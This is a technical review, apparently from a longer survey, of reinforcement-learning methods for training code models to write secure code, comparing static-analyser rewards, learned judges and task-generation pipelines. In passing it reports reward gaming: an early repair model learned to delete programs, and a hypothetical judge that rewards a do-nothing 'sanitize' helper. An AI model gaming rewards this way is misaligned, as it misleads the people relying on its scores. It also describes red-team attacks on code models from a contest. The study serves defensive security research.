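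The paper traces one example from a C function that reads a default directory from a configuration file. The function's weakness is CWE-59, in which a program follows a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to somewhere it shouldn't go. From this snippet, the model came up with three scenarios that became coding tasks: a system that stores the output of software builds (Python), a deployment tool (Java), and a music program that looks for plug-ins in folders the user has chosen (JavaScript).

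The music task is to return the paths in a list that exist and are directories. The obvious solution follows symbolic links, but whether that is a vulnerability depends on who can create the links. A musician who has linked to a plug-in folder presumably wants the program to find it. A checker could reasonably pass or fail the same program, so verdicts within a group might differ because the checker is inconsistent, not because some programs are more secure.

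### What each method can miss

Although SecCoderX starts from real code, it takes the weakness from the CWE catalogue, as ProSec does. The prompt its model uses to write the final task contains the application description and the CWE's definition but not the original snippet, so the real code supplies only the setting.

ProSec and SecCoderX still have different gaps. ProSec covers the scenarios that a general model associates with a CWE, which are likely to be the textbook ones. SecCoderX has more varied settings, but they come from faults that somebody found and fixed. Xu and colleagues argue that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit their code, so repositories may not contain many of the mistakes that models make. Neither PrimeVul nor R2Vul contains Python, so every Python task in SecCoderX is based on code in another language, and errors specific to Python's libraries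 appear only if the task-writing model adds them.

Both methods also produce small programs, at most 100 lines for ProSec and 300 for SecCoderX, so faults that depend on how several files interact will be rare in either set.

For GRPO, the most important property of a task is how often the model being trained gets it wrong. Wu and colleagues dropped tasks that their starting model answered in fewer than five lines, but didn't select tasks by failure rate. Their tasks must still have produced a fair number of mixed groups, because removing the vulnerability reward lowered the trained model's average security rate by about six points.

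Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, measure each prompt's failure rate directly by running it repeatedly on the target model and counting how often Semgrep, a static analyser, flags the output. A language model then rephrases the prompt, and they measure the new version the same way. The new version replaces the old one if it fails more often; if it fails less often, it does so with a probability equal to the new rate divided by the old. Because each rephrasing starts from the current version, the prompts drift further from the original than they would if the model kept rephrasing the same one. This method was up to twice as successful at finding new prompts that led to vulnerable code.

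Einstein and colleagues use the prompts to improve a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) without changing the model's weights. The search could supply tasks for GRPO as well, but it would need a different target, because it favours prompts on which the model always fails over those on which it fails half the time. The failure rates would also need to be remeasured during training. If a model's failure rate falls from 17.5 to 3 percent, the share of mixed groups falls from 78.5 to about 22 percent, and the tasks that were useful at the start provide little further training signal.

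### Whether the tasks resemble real requests

Developers don't write prompts to provoke weaknesses, so a model trained on prompts chosen for that purpose could learn to be careful only with tasks that resemble them. Einstein and colleagues make a related objection to ProSec: training on its modified instructions may push a model away from its usual inputs and damage its coding ability. They didn't compare their method with ProSec, so their paper doesn't test this objection. Wu and colleagues measured a fall in ESR for ProSec, which is consistent with the objection, but other parts of the method could have caused the fall.

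Ordinary instruction sets don't represent real work well either. They contain many self-contained exercises, while working programmers build login pages and file uploads. Kadam found that agents in real repositories wrote working but insecure code on four in ten tasks, far above the 0.7 percent figure, which describes a dataset. Tasks chosen to provoke insecure code may be closer to a web developer's usual work than a standard instruction set is.

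The best evidence that lessons from synthetic tasks carry over to real ones comes from Einstein and colleagues' test on 203 Python tasks taken from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. System prompts tuned on synthetic tasks raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by up to 13.5 percent. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had condensed each session into one self-contained request, so the tasks were tidier than those in real use. Semgrep was also used both to tune the prompts and to grade the results. Even if tuned system prompts carry over, changes to a model's weights may not.

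Newer models still fail on synthetic tasks. Einstein and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 250 harmless-looking prompts, told them to write secure code and named the relevant weaknesses. On average, 23 percent of the programs were still vulnerable, and 12.7 percent were vulnerable but passed their unit tests. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the prompts came from a search for tasks that had already produced flagged code. But a trainer would choose tasks the same way, and at a 23 percent rate, up to 88 percent of groups of eight programs would contain both secure and vulnerable ones.

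### Whether prompts should mention security

The prompt templates for ProSec and SecCoderX both forbid hints about the weakness. A hint can make every rollout secure, which leaves GRPO with no differences in security to learn from. It may also teach the model to write secure code only when asked, and most users won't ask for it.

By contrast, some of the prompts Liu and colleagues use for PurpCode explicitly require an unsafe method such as `os.system`. A model can write secure code only by disobeying the request, so these prompts train it to resist bad instructions more than to choose secure methods on its own.

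A ban on hints is hard to enforce. SecCoderX's build-system task, from the symbolic-link example, includes an instruction to check that the user's path stays inside the workspace and a warning about `../` "or other tricks". This reveals a closely related weakness, path traversal, though a program that checks only the text of the path could still follow a symbolic link out of the workspace. Einstein and colleagues filter their prompts for words from the CWE's title, which would have missed this hint. They also add general phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized", so their tasks are ones that models get wrong even after a reminder.

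Removing every mention of security can make a task ambiguous. If the build-system task didn't say that files must stay inside the workspace, a program that wrote elsewhere might be doing what the user wanted, and the checker would have no clear basis for failing it. CWEval's redirect task states which domain visitors may go to, as any developer would, but doesn't point out that `attack-example.com` also ends in `example.com`. Training tasks can likewise state what the program must protect without describing the attack. This approach still needs to be tested by comparing the same tasks with and without hints.

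## Taking the reward from a static analyser

Online training needs a security verdict on every program the policy writes. A static analyser can supply one for any task because it needs neither a reference solution nor a hand-written attack. Three projects from 2025 trained models on analyser verdicts: ReaL, PurpCode and a code-repair project by Purpl3pwn3rs, a Carnegie Mellon team. All three report large gains, but they also measured those gains mostly with an analyser.

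### How an analyser reaches its verdict

Suppose visitors to the shop can also choose how to sort their search results:

```python
def search(conn, term, order):
    if order not in ("name", "price"):
        order = "name"
    sql = "SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ? ORDER BY " + order
    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute(sql, (term,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

A placeholder can stand for a value but not a column name, so the function pastes `order` into the command. The command is still safe because the `if` statement replaces anything other than "name" or "price".

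Yao and colleagues' detector for ReaL traces data from sources (here `term` and `order`) to sinks (here `cur.execute`). It first gives every assignment its own name (static single assignment form), which distinguishes the visitor's `order` from the replacement value. It then follows each value along every route the program can take. `term` reaches the sink through the parameter slot, which is a sanitiser (a step that makes outside data harmless). `order` reaches it through `sql`, so the verdict depends on whether the detector's rules count the `if` statement as a sanitiser.

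If they don't, the analyser raises a false alarm. If they count every such test, the analyser will miss a program that compares `order` with a list the visitor also supplied. Yao and colleagues chose the cautious rule, partly because they wanted the policy to write code that is easier to reason about. After a false alarm here, for instance, the policy could learn to write this instead:

```python
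column = "price" if order == "price" else "name"
```

If the function pastes `column` into the command, it inserts only fixed text. No path leads from `order` to the database, and even a crude analyser can detect that.

The detector tracks the order of statements, so it still flags code that cleans a value only after the query has run. It doesn't distinguish between calls to the same helper function, so one unsafe call can make a safe one look unsafe. Yao and colleagues found this precise enough for the short, self-contained programs that models write in training.

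Tracing data works best for injection faults. ReaL's list of 18 CWEs also includes missing authorisation (CWE-862), where the code lacks a necessary check. A function that deletes an account without checking who is calling it may contain no suspicious data flow, and whether it needs the check depends on the rest of the application.

### Turning findings into a reward

An analyser returns a list of findings, but training requires a numerical reward. The simplest rule gives 1 to a program with no findings and 0 to any other. The reward could also decrease as the number or severity of findings increases.

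The choice matters most when every program in a group has a fault. Take four rollouts for one task, and suppose that the graded rewards are 1/(1 + n). When grading by count, n is the number of findings. When grading by severity, an SQL injection adds ten to n and an unclosed file adds one. GRPO would then give these advantages:

| Findings in the program | All-or-nothing | By count | By severity |
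|---|---|---|---|
| One SQL injection | 0 | +0.96 | −0.83 |
| One unclosed file | 0 | +0.96 | +1.59 |
| Three unclosed files | 0 | −1.35 | +0.11 |
| One SQL injection, one unclosed file | 0 | −0.58 | −0.87 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives the policy no training signal from this group. Counting faults does give a signal, but the program with a single SQL injection gets one of the two highest advantages, so the update makes that injection more probable. Weighting faults by severity corrects this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the update still makes some faulty programs more probable.

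ReaL and PurpCode both use all-or-nothing rewards. PurpCode uses severity only as a cut-off, since its analyser, Amazon's CodeGuru, reports findings of medium severity and above. An unclosed file can therefore reduce a program's reward as much as a command injection. PurpCode lists both among the most common faults in the code its training tasks are based on.

Graded analyser rewards exist outside security. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (May 2026) scales the findings of Pylint, which checks the general quality of Python code, to a number between 0 and 1. The same approach could work for a security analyser, but the table shows why a plain count of findings would be risky.

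### ReaL's results

Yao and colleagues presented ReaL at NeurIPS 2025. They wrote their own detector because CodeQL proved "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that CodeQL passed nearly everything. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO on two sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing, covering 17 CWEs. SafeSQL has 339 for training and 85 for testing, all about SQL injection, presumably an eighteenth CWE.

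The fairest comparison is between the static analyser reward and imitation, which trained the same models on safe reference solutions to the same tasks. SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec all did far worse than both on SecCodePLT+, but none of them trained on these tasks. SVEN and SafeCoder use their own training data, and CodeGuard+ and PromSec involve no training.

| Model size and training | Working (SecCodePLT+) | Secure (SecCodePLT+) | Both (SecCodePLT+) | Both (SafeSQL) |
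|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, untrained | 13% | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 billion, imitation | 87% | 51% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.5 billion, ReaL | 59% | 80% | 40% | 69% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 28% | 34% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 billion, imitation | 89% | 51% | 46% | 68% |
| 3 billion, ReaL | 74% | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| 7 billion, untrained | 30% | 39% | 11% | 59% |
| 7 billion, imitation | 87% | 51% | 46% | 73% |
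| 7 billion, ReaL | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% |

Imitation did better than ReaL in one case, the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, where it produced 75 programs that were both working and secure, against ReaL's 65. Chance could explain a difference of ten tasks out of 164. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to the model's limited capacity, since reinforcement learning needs a reasonably good starting point. The untrained model wrote a program that was both working and secure for only 6 of the 164 tasks, so under reinforcement learning it rarely had a fully successful attempt to learn from, while imitation gave it one every time. On SafeSQL, where the same model started at 20 percent, ReaL did better.

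The models trained by imitation copied solutions that were supposed to be safe. Nearly nine in ten of their programs worked, but the detector passed only half of them, whatever the model's size. The models may have learned what the solutions did but not their security precautions. The detector may also reject many of the reference solutions, which is plausible for a tool that allows false alarms. In that case, part of ReaL's lead would come from learning to avoid false alarms. Running the detector on the reference solutions would show whether it rejects them, but the paper's main results don't include that check.

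Models trained with ReaL learned security faster than correctness. In one SafeSQL task, the smallest model at first pasted the user's input into the query and wrote AND where the task called for OR. Later in training it used placeholders but still wrote AND, and it got both right only towards the end. Using placeholders is one habit that works for every query, whereas getting the conditions right requires understanding each task. This probably explains why the two larger models reached 100 percent security on SafeSQL while about one in seven of their programs still failed the unit tests.

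### Detector rewards and security tests

Both datasets come with security tests, which run a program and check that it behaves safely. Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models with these tests in place of the detector, keeping the functional reward. They conclude that the detector is the better source of reward. The SecCodePLT+ results were as follows.

| Model size | Secure, trained on tests | Secure, trained on detector | Working, trained on tests | Working, trained on detector |
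|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 80% | 46% | 59% |
| 3 billion | 46% | 85% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 83% | 63% | 76% |

The "secure" columns can't support that conclusion, because "secure" here means that the detector found nothing, and only one of the two sets of models had trained on the detector's verdicts. By the detector's measure, the smallest model's security score fell slightly after training on security tests, from 36 percent to 34. Either the tests taught it very little, or it learned to write programs that pass the tests but that the detector flags.

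The "working" columns are better evidence because the same unit tests graded both sets of models and the detector wasn't involved. Models trained on the detector wrote more working programs at every size. This may be because a program must roughly work before it can pass a security test, so a weak model rarely earns that reward. The detector can reward a safe query even if the program returns the wrong rows. A fair comparison of security would grade both sets of models with both the security tests and the detector, and ideally with a third checker that neither set had trained on.

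On SafeSQL, the larger models trained on tests passed the detector 88 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those trained on the detector. The two rewards agree much more closely there, probably because a parameterised query passes both the tests and the detector.

### PurpCode: rules first, then rewards

PurpCode, which Liu and colleagues also presented at NeurIPS 2025, won as a defence in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some university teams trained code models and others attacked them. The attackers tried to make the models write insecure code and help with cyberattacks, so PurpCode trains models to avoid both.

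Before any reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues train the model on explicit rules. For example, a Python program should read YAML, a format for configuration files, with `yaml.safe_load`, because `yaml.load` can run code hidden in the file. They show the model a task with the rules that apply to it, and ask it to reason about them before answering. They sample eight responses per task, keep one that passes the relevant checks, and fine-tune the model on it with only a short reminder in place of the rules, so the model has to learn to recall them. In a preliminary experiment without this stage, reinforcement learning was ineffective because the untrained model couldn't produce useful reasoning about security.

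The model then trains with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts of four kinds, each with its own checker:

| Prompts | Number | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that invite insecure code | 78,000 | CodeGuru |
| Ordinary coding tasks | 46,000 | Unit tests |
| Questions about security | 11,000 | Language-model judge, to catch needless refusals |
| Requests for help with attacks | 8,000 | Language-model judge, to catch harmful help |

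A response generally earns 1 if it passes every check that applies to it and 0 otherwise. The security and functional rewards come from different prompts, so on a task that invites insecure code, a program earns the full reward if CodeGuru finds nothing, whether or not the program works. ReaL instead applies both checks to the same program.

Liu and colleagues tested each stage on Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model. Each result is the share of answers that were secure or, on CWEval, both secure and working.

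| Test | Graded by | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Prompts from attacking teams | CodeGuru | 48% | 59% | 79% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 40% | 55% | 98% |
| CWEval (Python) | Tests and CodeQL | 48% | 52% | 52% |

CodeQL graded the answers on CodeLMSec, so the rise there shows that the model learned more than CodeGuru's particular rules. But CodeLMSec doesn't check whether programs work. SafeCoder also scored 98 percent on it, and only 20 percent on CWEval. PurpCode's trained model gave appropriate answers to 97 to 99 percent of harmless prompts, so its high score doesn't come from refusing to answer.

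CWEval is the only one of the four tests that runs the code, and reinforcement learning did not change the score on it. All the CWEval scores in the paper are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests the test has 25 tasks, so the whole improvement over the original model is probably one task. ProSec, the preference-pair method, scored 56 percent, one task more than PurpCode. A test this small can't rule out a moderate gain, but its results don't support the large gains the analysers recorded. Ordinary coding ability barely changed, rising 2.5 points on one benchmark and falling about 2 on another.

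The final 32-billion-parameter model also beat several leading models of mid-2025. On CyberSecEval it wrote secure code 81 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. CodeGuru graded this comparison as well, so the lead may partly reflect PurpCode's training on CodeGuru's rules.

### A model that repairs code

The Purpl3pwn3rs team entered the same contest with a different design, which Naik, Xie and colleagues describe in *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*. A second model, called a refiner, reads the first model's finished program and rewrites it if it finds a vulnerability. Because the refiner works from the whole program, it can take into account later code that isn't available to a model generating one token at a time.

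The refiner is a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon gave every defending team. The team first trained it by imitation on about 32,000 pairs of insecure and repaired programs, plus 3,000 secure programs that it should leave unchanged. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if CodeGuru passed the repaired program, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if the refiner produced no code. After an early version learned to delete the program, the team scaled the reward for a successful repair by a language-model judge's rating of the fix.

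After GRPO on the imitation data alone, the refiner often failed in the same ways as before. The team suspected that the examples were too easy, so they used GRPO to train another model to write vulnerable programs that the imitation-trained refiner couldn't fix. This gave them 52,000 harder examples, 84 percent of which contained several types of vulnerability. They then trained the final refiner on a mix of both sets. The table gives the share of programs in which CodeGuru found no vulnerability after repair.

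| Programs to repair | Imitation only | With GRPO | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the imitation data | 86% | 97% | 83% |
| Written to defeat the refiner | 31% | 97% | 16% |
| From the contest's third tournament | 46% | 85% | 60% |

Most of the gain on real attacks came from training on the judge's verdicts, and the harder examples added less. In a separate comparison on logs from the contest, imitation alone repaired 52 percent of the programs. GRPO on the same imitation data, with the judge and a limit on reasoning length, raised this to 88 percent, and switching to the harder examples raised it to 95 percent.

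CodeGuru supplied both the reward and these results. This made sense for the contest, because the organisers also used CodeGuru to decide whether an attack had succeeded, but it makes the comparison with Claude hard to interpret. Claude received a written guide to secure coding but had never been trained on CodeGuru's findings, and a fix that removes a real weakness can still break another of CodeGuru's rules.

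These figures also don't show that the repaired programs work. Naik and colleagues ran unit tests on a set of coding problems and found that adding the refiner left the pass rate unchanged. But the problems resemble programming-contest exercises, which offer few chances to write insecure code, so the result mainly shows that the refiner leaves harmless programs alone. When it does change a program, the only check that the program still works is the judge's rating during training. The repairs could also be long. Naik and colleagues warn that a few lines of code might grow to hundreds, and an early version was so wordy that it caused timeouts in the third tournament. They then cut the reward for any successful repair of 800 tokens or more to a tenth of its usual value.

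The team ran into the problem of unanimous groups when they trained the model that writes the first answer. The model already withstood about 90 percent of the attacks in its training data, and every rollout received the same reward on nearly 90 percent of the prompts. After they rebalanced the data, that share of prompts was still 87.5 percent.

### Weaknesses without a rule

An analyser can find only what its rules describe. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, while the CWE catalogue that Liu and colleagues cite has 943 entries, though many of these don't apply to Python. From a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, they gathered 8,005 samples of Python code as it stood before a security fix. CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in 1,934 of them, or 24 percent. This is only a rough guide to how much CodeGuru misses, because some of the other samples may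 be harmless code that the same fix also changed, or may be dangerous only in combination with other files. But it suggests that a program could contain many kinds of real fault and still earn the full security reward.

If the analyser has no rule for a weakness, its verdict on that weakness is the same for every program. The security reward then has no direct effect on how often the policy writes the weakness, which leaves only the functional reward to shape that part of the code. Training on unit tests alone made Yao and colleagues' models less secure, so such a weakness might become more common during security training. Habits learned from the other rules could counteract this.

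PurpCode's tasks have the same gaps as its reward. Liu and colleagues built them from code in which CodeGuru had confirmed a vulnerability, so the tasks rarely elicit weaknesses that CodeGuru can't detect. To widen the range, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write programs that break rarely violated rules. This added five CWEs and triggered 16 more CodeGuru detectors, but it couldn't add weaknesses that CodeGuru has no detector for.

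### False alarms

A false alarm does little harm when a safe alternative is just as easy to write. One of PurpCode's rules gives `subprocess.run("ls -l", shell=True)` as a bad example. The command is fixed text, so an attacker can't change it, and the warning is a false alarm. But a model that learns to write `subprocess.run(["ls", "-l"])` instead loses nothing, and will be safer when part of the command does come from a user.

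False alarms do more harm when the task requires code that the analyser flags. If a user asks for a tool that runs shell commands typed by an administrator, the analyser may flag every working answer. The policy can then earn the security reward only by leaving out the feature. With ReaL's equal weights, a working program that triggers a false alarm earns 0.5, and so does a program that runs, passes no tests and has no findings, so the reward on such a task does not discourage useless code.

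Accepting false alarms to catch more faults is still defensible for a training reward. When the detector wrongly flags a safe program, the policy can usually find another safe way to write it, but a missed fault earns the full reward each time the policy repeats it. Accepting false alarms is less suitable for grading. The detector passed only 34 to 39 percent of the untrained models' programs on SecCodePLT+, and if many of the failures were false alarms, both the original problem and ReaL's improvement look larger than they are.

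### Code that must compile, and running time

Wu and colleagues' objection that many analysers need compilable code applies particularly to C and C++, where a single function may refer to types and libraries defined elsewhere. Python analysers can usually read a function on its own. ReaL, PurpCode and the refiner all trained on Python, so their results are weak evidence about whether analyser rewards would work for C, where memory errors such as buffer overflows are a major concern.

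Code that an analyser can't read also needs its own score. If a program with a syntax error produced no findings, it would count as perfectly secure. ReaL prevents this by penalising programs that won't run. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* applies Pylint only to programs that parse, because Pylint's findings on the others are unreliable.

Better engineering can remove some of the time an analyser adds to training. Liu and colleagues first ran CodeGuru separately on each response, but its startup time made training unacceptably slow. They then packed many programs into one request, as if they were files in the same project, and balanced the batches by number of lines. This let them check thousands of programs in under a minute. One full update of their 14-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes, so the analyser no longer accounted for most of the training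 time.

Training the refiner was a smaller run, but it still took about 60 hours on a single machine, compared with 2 hours for the imitation stage. The run consisted of 1,000 updates of 160 repairs each, at roughly three and a half minutes per update. That time also includes generating the repairs and running the judge, and Naik and colleagues don't say how much of it CodeGuru took.

Wu and colleagues make the strongest case against analyser rewards. They compared analysers with their own vulnerability reward model on four sets of labelled code, measuring running time and F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found. They report that the analysers were slower and less accurate on comparable hardware. However, they were promoting their model as a replacement, and the test favours it. Detection datasets consist largely of isolated functions, which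 many analysers can't process properly, and the reward model is designed to be given the name of the weakness to look for. PurpCode's batching also shows that an analyser can be fast enough for Python. Their objection is much harder to answer for single functions in C or for weaknesses that no rule describes.

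## Taking the reward from a trained detector or a language-model judge

A language model can read a fragment of code in any common programming language, whether or not it compiles, and will always return a verdict. It can also use the meaning of names and data. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a Python function that writes a cloud server's settings to a log file. The settings can contain passwords and keys, so logging them is a vulnerability (CWE-532), but to detect it a checker has to know what a field called `user-data` is likely to hold. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model that had not been trained for this task, called the function safe on the grounds that logging is normal practice.

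Mistakes like that are a typical drawback of using a learned judge. An analyser's errors follow from its rules, so when CodeQL misses an unsafe redirect because the domain name is in a variable, somebody can find the rule and rewrite it. A language model's error has no written rule behind it, so only testing will reveal it. A model that accepts code fragments may also lack the information it needs. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, point out that models given a single function tend to make assumptions about the rest of the program, for instance that no other code has cleaned the input.

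### SecCoderX's vulnerability reward model

Wu and colleagues trained the judge for SecCoderX in three steps, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model.

1. They collected functions from vulnerability detection datasets. Each comes with a CWE and a label, vulnerable or not.
2. They gave GPT-4.1 the functions with their CWEs and labels, and had it write out the reasoning: what the code does, which weaknesses such code might have, and whether each one is present. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these examples, which cover 144 CWEs and nine languages.
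3. They trained the result with GRPO on the R2Vul dataset. The model wrote ten analyses of each function, and an analysis earned 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Nothing in this step graded the reasoning.

When the judge is used to train a code model, a rollout gets 2 points if the judge classifies it as secure and 0 otherwise. Other parts of the reward protect the program's functionality. The judge is also given the CWE to look for, because every SecCoderX task was written to provoke a particular one.

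Label accuracy limits what such a judge can learn. Wu and colleagues say they chose datasets with few labelling errors, but they name the second source of their reasoning examples as DiverseVul in one place and CrossVul in another. Weyssow and colleagues cite earlier checks that found only 60 percent of DiverseVul's labels and 48 percent of CrossVul's to be correct. Such datasets usually label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, but fixes often change unrelated code too.

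For R2Vul, Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how directly each changed function caused the vulnerability, and kept only those with the top rating. Of about 20,000 JavaScript functions, 1,093 survived this and some routine filtering. Three of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining vulnerable functions, and a majority confirmed the label for 93. (Their dataset includes Python. Wu and colleagues list C++ instead, so they may have used a different version.)

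### What the accuracy figures mean

Wu and colleagues compared their judge with other models on four sets of labelled code. The judge's average F1 was 67.90, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.34 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 65.09, both of which also received the name of the CWE. But a judge that called every program vulnerable would score 66.7 on an evenly split test, since it would catch every vulnerable program and be right about half of those it flagged. Weyssow and colleagues found that MSIVD, an earlier detector, flagged nearly everything and still got an F1 of about 66.

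For training, the useful figures are how often secure code earns the reward and how often vulnerable code does. They can be estimated from precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags). The SecCoderX judge averages 59.37 percent precision and 81.20 percent recall. Take 100 vulnerable and 100 secure programs, and treat the averages as if they came from a single test. The judge flags 81.2 of the vulnerable programs. These make up 59.37 percent of all its alarms, so the number of secure programs it flags is

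$$\frac{81.2}{0.5937} - 81.2 \approx 55.6$$

Secure code therefore earns the reward about 44 percent of the time, and vulnerable code about 19 percent. The same calculation gives the following results for the other models and for versions of the judge with parts of its training left out.

| Judge | Average F1 | Secure code that passes | Vulnerable code that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.71 | 66% | 44% |
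| Fine-tuned without reasoning | 53.75 | 70% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 62.61 | 65% | 37% |
| Full SecCoderX judge | 67.90 | 44% | 19% |
| Full judge, CWE not named | 63.98 | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.34 | 48% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.09 | 17% | 12% |

Reasoning clearly helped. Fine-tuning without it made the judge slightly worse than the untrained model, while fine-tuning with it widened the gap between the two pass rates from 21 points to 28. Wu and colleagues credit GRPO with a further improvement because F1 rose from 62.61 to 67.90, but by this estimate the gap stayed about the same, at 26 points. GRPO seems to have made the judge flag more code, both secure and vulnerable, which raises F1 without making the judge better at telling them apart.

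The full judge is about as good as GPT-4.1 and small enough to run on thousands of rollouts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags so much code that its verdicts carry little information. The two language models that Dai and colleagues tested by hand had a similar problem.

The averages also hide large differences between the four tests. These estimates again assume that each test is evenly split.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Secure code that passes | Vulnerable code that passes |
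|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50% | 81% | 20% | 19% |
| SVEN | 58% | 84% | 39% | 16% |
| ProSec | 57% | 89% | 32% | 11% |
| R2Vul | 73% | 71% | 73% | 29% |

On PrimeVul, which contains only C and C++, the judge does no better than guessing. Its best result is on R2Vul, the dataset it was trained on with GRPO. R2Vul is also easier in one respect, because Weyssow and colleagues deliberately included safe functions unrelated to the vulnerable ones. A judge can do well there partly by recognising the kind of function that tends to have vulnerabilities. PrimeVul's samples appear to be nearly identical versions of a function, before and after a fix.

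A GRPO group looks more like the PrimeVul case because it contains several attempts at one task. The ProSec set is probably the best guide, because models wrote its programs for tasks meant to provoke a weakness. In that set, secure code is about three times as likely as vulnerable code to pass.

### How a policy learns from unreliable verdicts

A policy can learn to write secure programs even from a judge that fails most of them, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. Suppose a group contains four secure and four vulnerable programs, and the judge passes 44 percent of secure programs and 19 percent of vulnerable ones. On average, 1.8 secure programs and 0.75 vulnerable ones earn the reward. About 30 percent of the rewarded programs are vulnerable, so many individual updates push the policy toward vulnerable code, but over many groups the updates favor secure code.

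The signal is much weaker than a perfect judge would give. In a large, evenly split group, a perfect judge would give every secure program an advantage of +1 and every vulnerable one −1. With this judge, the average advantages are about +0.28 and −0.28. Noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so training needs roughly 13 times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal.

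The judge's reward did improve security in SecCoderX. The six-point loss of security without it was measured on CyberSecEval and CWEval, neither of which uses the judge for grading.

The judge's precision falls as the policy produces fewer vulnerable rollouts, but the reward still favors secure code. If only 17.5 percent of rollouts are vulnerable, about three quarters of the judge's alarms are false, yet it still passes 44 percent of secure code and 19 percent of vulnerable code. Weyssow and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added safe functions to their Java test. With ten safe functions for every vulnerable one, their 1.5-billion-parameter detector's F1 fell from 85 to 39. The added safe functions alone explain most of that drop, since F1 would have fallen to about 43 even if the detector's error rates had not changed.

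### Errors that do not average out

The calculation above assumes that errors are random. A judge's actual errors depend on the program's contents, and some are harmless. If the judge wrongly fails every answer to a particular task, it gives them all the same reward, so training on that task wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false.

Errors are damaging when they favour one kind of program within a group. Suppose the judge tends to pass programs that contain a helper function called `sanitize`, even one that does nothing. If 5 percent of vulnerable programs contain such a helper and 80 percent of those pass, while about 16 percent of the other vulnerable programs pass, the overall figure is still 19 percent, so the judge's test scores look the same as before. But a vulnerable program with the helper now receives the reward more often than a secure program does. More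 rollouts only train the policy more reliably to add the helper. As these programs become more common, an error that hardly affected the judge's test results can come to dominate the reward.

A judge's average accuracy is not enough to show that it is safe to use as a reward. Developers also need to check its errors on the policy's programs throughout training, because those programs drift away from the ones in the original test.

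### The price of naming the weakness

Telling the judge which CWE to look for replaces an open search with a yes-or-no question. Without the CWE's name, the gap between the pass rates for secure and vulnerable code falls from about 26 points to 12, so naming the CWE accounts for more than half of the judge's ability to tell them apart.

A judge that looks for one weakness may pass a program that has another. For example, the shop's search task might be written to provoke SQL injection. One rollout uses a parameterised query but also prints the visitor's search term on the results page without filtering it, which allows cross-site scripting. A judge looking for SQL injection can correctly find none, so the program receives the full security reward. If printing the term unfiltered is also the easiest way to write the page, training may make that fault more common.

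Wu and colleagues' tests of the judge don't measure this risk, because the CWE they supply is the one the label is about. The risk would also be hard to measure with detection datasets because, as Li and colleagues note, they record whether a function has one particular known vulnerability, and any other flaws are unknown.

A trainer could run the judge several times on each rollout, with a different CWE each time. This would take more compute, and false alarms would add up. At the judge's average rate, a secure program would face a 56 percent chance of a false alarm for each CWE on the list, although that rate may be lower for weaknesses unrelated to the task. An option that takes less compute is to use the named CWE for the reward and check a sample of the rollouts for other weaknesses with an analyser.

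### Which training makes a better detector

R2Vul is both a dataset and a method for training a detector on bad reasoning as well as good. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first explains why a function's correct label applies. It is then given the opposite label and argues for that instead. The detector, a smaller model, learns to prefer the first explanation through Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation of the good explanation with a penalty for assigning the bad one too high a probability.

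In Weyssow and colleagues' own tests, their 1.5-billion-parameter R2Vul model reached an F1 of 79 on Python, compared with 73 for the same model trained only on the good explanations. On Java, the R2Vul model caught 92 percent of the vulnerable functions, while the analysers Semgrep and SonarQube each caught 2 percent or less.

Other researchers' tests are much less favourable. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter R2Vul model was no better than guessing on PrimeVul, although it was not given the name of the CWE and the other models were.

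Li and colleagues used a stricter test, in which each pair contains a C or C++ function before and after a security fix. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it finds the known vulnerability in the first version, identifies its cause correctly, and recognises that the vulnerability is absent from the second. They trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways.

| Training | Pairs judged correctly |
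|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| R2Vul's method | 5.4% |
| GRPO, rewarded for the right label | 11.5% |
| Imitation | 15.0% |
| Imitation, then ORPO | 15.1% |
| Imitation, then direct preference optimization | 16.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO, rewarded for the right explanation | 21.1% |

The best result is low, though close to the 22.5 percent that DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, achieved. The test is harder than the SecCoderX judge's task because the detector must find the weakness without being given its name.

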